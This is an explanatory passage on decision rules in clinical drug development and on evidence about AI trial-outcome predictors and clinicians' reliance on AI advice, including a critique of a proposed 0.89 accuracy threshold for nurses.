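Frewer and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making in early clinical drug development*, describe one such rule. The team sets a minimum effect that would make the drug worth having and a target effect that would make it competitive. A typical version continues if there is at least an 80% chance that the effect exceeds the minimum and more than a 10% chance that it exceeds the target. It stops if the chance of exceeding the target is 10% or less. With a minimum of 2 points, a target of 5 and a standard error of 2.5, the rule gives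 these decisions:

| Phase 2 result | Chance of exceeding the minimum | Chance of exceeding the target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 88% | 50% | Continue |
| 3 points | 66% | 21% | Pause |
| 1 point | 34% | 5% | Stop |

A pause works like abstention. It is useful only if the company can learn more, for instance from another small trial or from patients it is still following. Otherwise the team will decide by the arguments that the rule was meant to exclude. The percentages in the rule are conventions. A company with a cheap phase 3 trial and a fatal disease to treat should accept a lower chance of exceeding the minimum than one with an expensive trial and several good competitors.

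### Models that predict trial results

AI models can estimate a trial's chance of success from its design, the disease, the drug's molecular target and the company's record. Lo, Siah and Wong (2019), in *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals*, reported AUCs of 0.78 for predicting approval from phase 2 and 0.81 from phase 3. These results came from tests on past drugs, which are vulnerable to leakage because companies update trial registries as trials progress. For example, a company may replace the planned number of patients with the number who took part, which is often small when a trial has stopped early for failure.

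Predictions published before the results are known are stronger evidence than tests on past trials. Aliper and colleagues (2023) tested a model from the company Insilico Medicine in both ways in *Prediction of Clinical Trials Outcomes Based on Target Choice and Clinical Trial Design with Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence*. On past trials held back to imitate real forecasting, the model had an AUC of 0.88 for predicting which drugs would move from phase 2 to phase 3. The researchers also published dated forecasts for several phase 2 trials that were still running, and the forecasts were correct for 79% of the trials that had since reported results.

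The 79% accuracy does not show that the model forecasts better than the base rate. At the industry's average failure rate, someone who predicted that every phase 2 drug would fail would be right 71% of the time. Even with 20 results, the 95% confidence interval around 79% would extend about 18 points either way. The test does show that the company was willing to be proved wrong, which most sellers of such models do not show.

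A model that can partly distinguish drugs that will fail from those that will succeed may still not change the decision. Suppose a model flags half of the phase 3 drugs that will fail and 15% of those that will succeed. A flagged drug's chance of approval falls from 52% to about 25%, which is still above the 20% threshold, so the company should continue. The flag would be more useful for choosing between two drugs when the company can afford only one trial, or as a reason to look for a flaw in the trial's design.

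### How clinicians use predictions

Clinicians sometimes accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, but the tests described so far assume that people always follow the prediction. Kücking and colleagues showed 223 doctors and nurses pictures of wounds with advice from an AI system. Tajima (2026) reports in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* that correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about ten, while incorrect advice made participants significantly less accurate.

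In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but those from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce the harm. By these figures, a hospital that couldn't tell which kind of model it had would need to be about 80% sure it was the standard one before expecting it to improve diagnoses.

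Clinicians can also fail to benefit from advice that is better than their own judgement. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The cases were written summaries that people had already prepared, which suits a language model, and current models are more capable. But the result shows that access to a good system is not enough if doctors don't know when to believe it.

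A person and a system together often fail to beat the better of the two, because following the system in a random share of cases only averages their accuracy. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, the clinician is right 80% of the time, and the clinician follows the system in a random 80% of cases. Together they are right in 88% of cases (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80%). Any other fixed rate of following also gives a result between 80% and 90%. To beat the system, the clinician has to overrule its advice more often when it is wrong than when it is right. In a yes-or-no decision, a clinician who overrules 5% of the right advice has to overrule more than 45% of the wrong advice to do better than the system alone.

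Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments from many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when advice about it is wrong. A hospital should therefore measure the accuracy of its staff and its AI system, separately and together, before deciding who has the final say.

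### The 0.89 figure for nursing

Tajima tried to calculate how accurate an AI system must be before nurses can safely use it. For an inexperienced nurse doing a complex task, the answer was about 0.89 if errors are to stay below 10%. In this model, a nurse makes an error only by following wrong advice, so

error rate = *R* × (1 − *A*),

where *A* is the system's accuracy and *R* is the share of its advice that the nurse follows. For this nurse, *R* = 0.671 + 0.301 × *A*. At an accuracy of 0.894, she follows 94% of the advice, and 94% of the 10.6% that is wrong comes to just under 10%.

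The estimate of how reliance rises with accuracy comes from three experiments in which 3,502 people recruited online used AI to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again, and none of the data came from nurses. Tajima chose the effects of experience and task complexity on theoretical grounds and describes the thresholds as illustrative.

The figure also depends less on human behaviour than it appears to. If the nurse followed all of the advice, the required accuracy would be exactly 0.90, and it can't be much lower for a nurse who follows nearly all of it. The confidence interval is narrow (0.877 to 0.898) for this reason, so its narrowness is not evidence that the figure holds for real nurses. Other assumptions matter more. A nurse who is right only 60% of the time when she overrules the system would need it to be 0.917 accurate. If nurses often caught wrong advice, the required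 accuracy would be much lower. For a target of 20% errors, it falls from 0.779 to 0.516 when they correct half of the mistakes they would otherwise have followed.

A hospital should not use 0.89 as a pass mark for a sepsis alert, because the formula counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.
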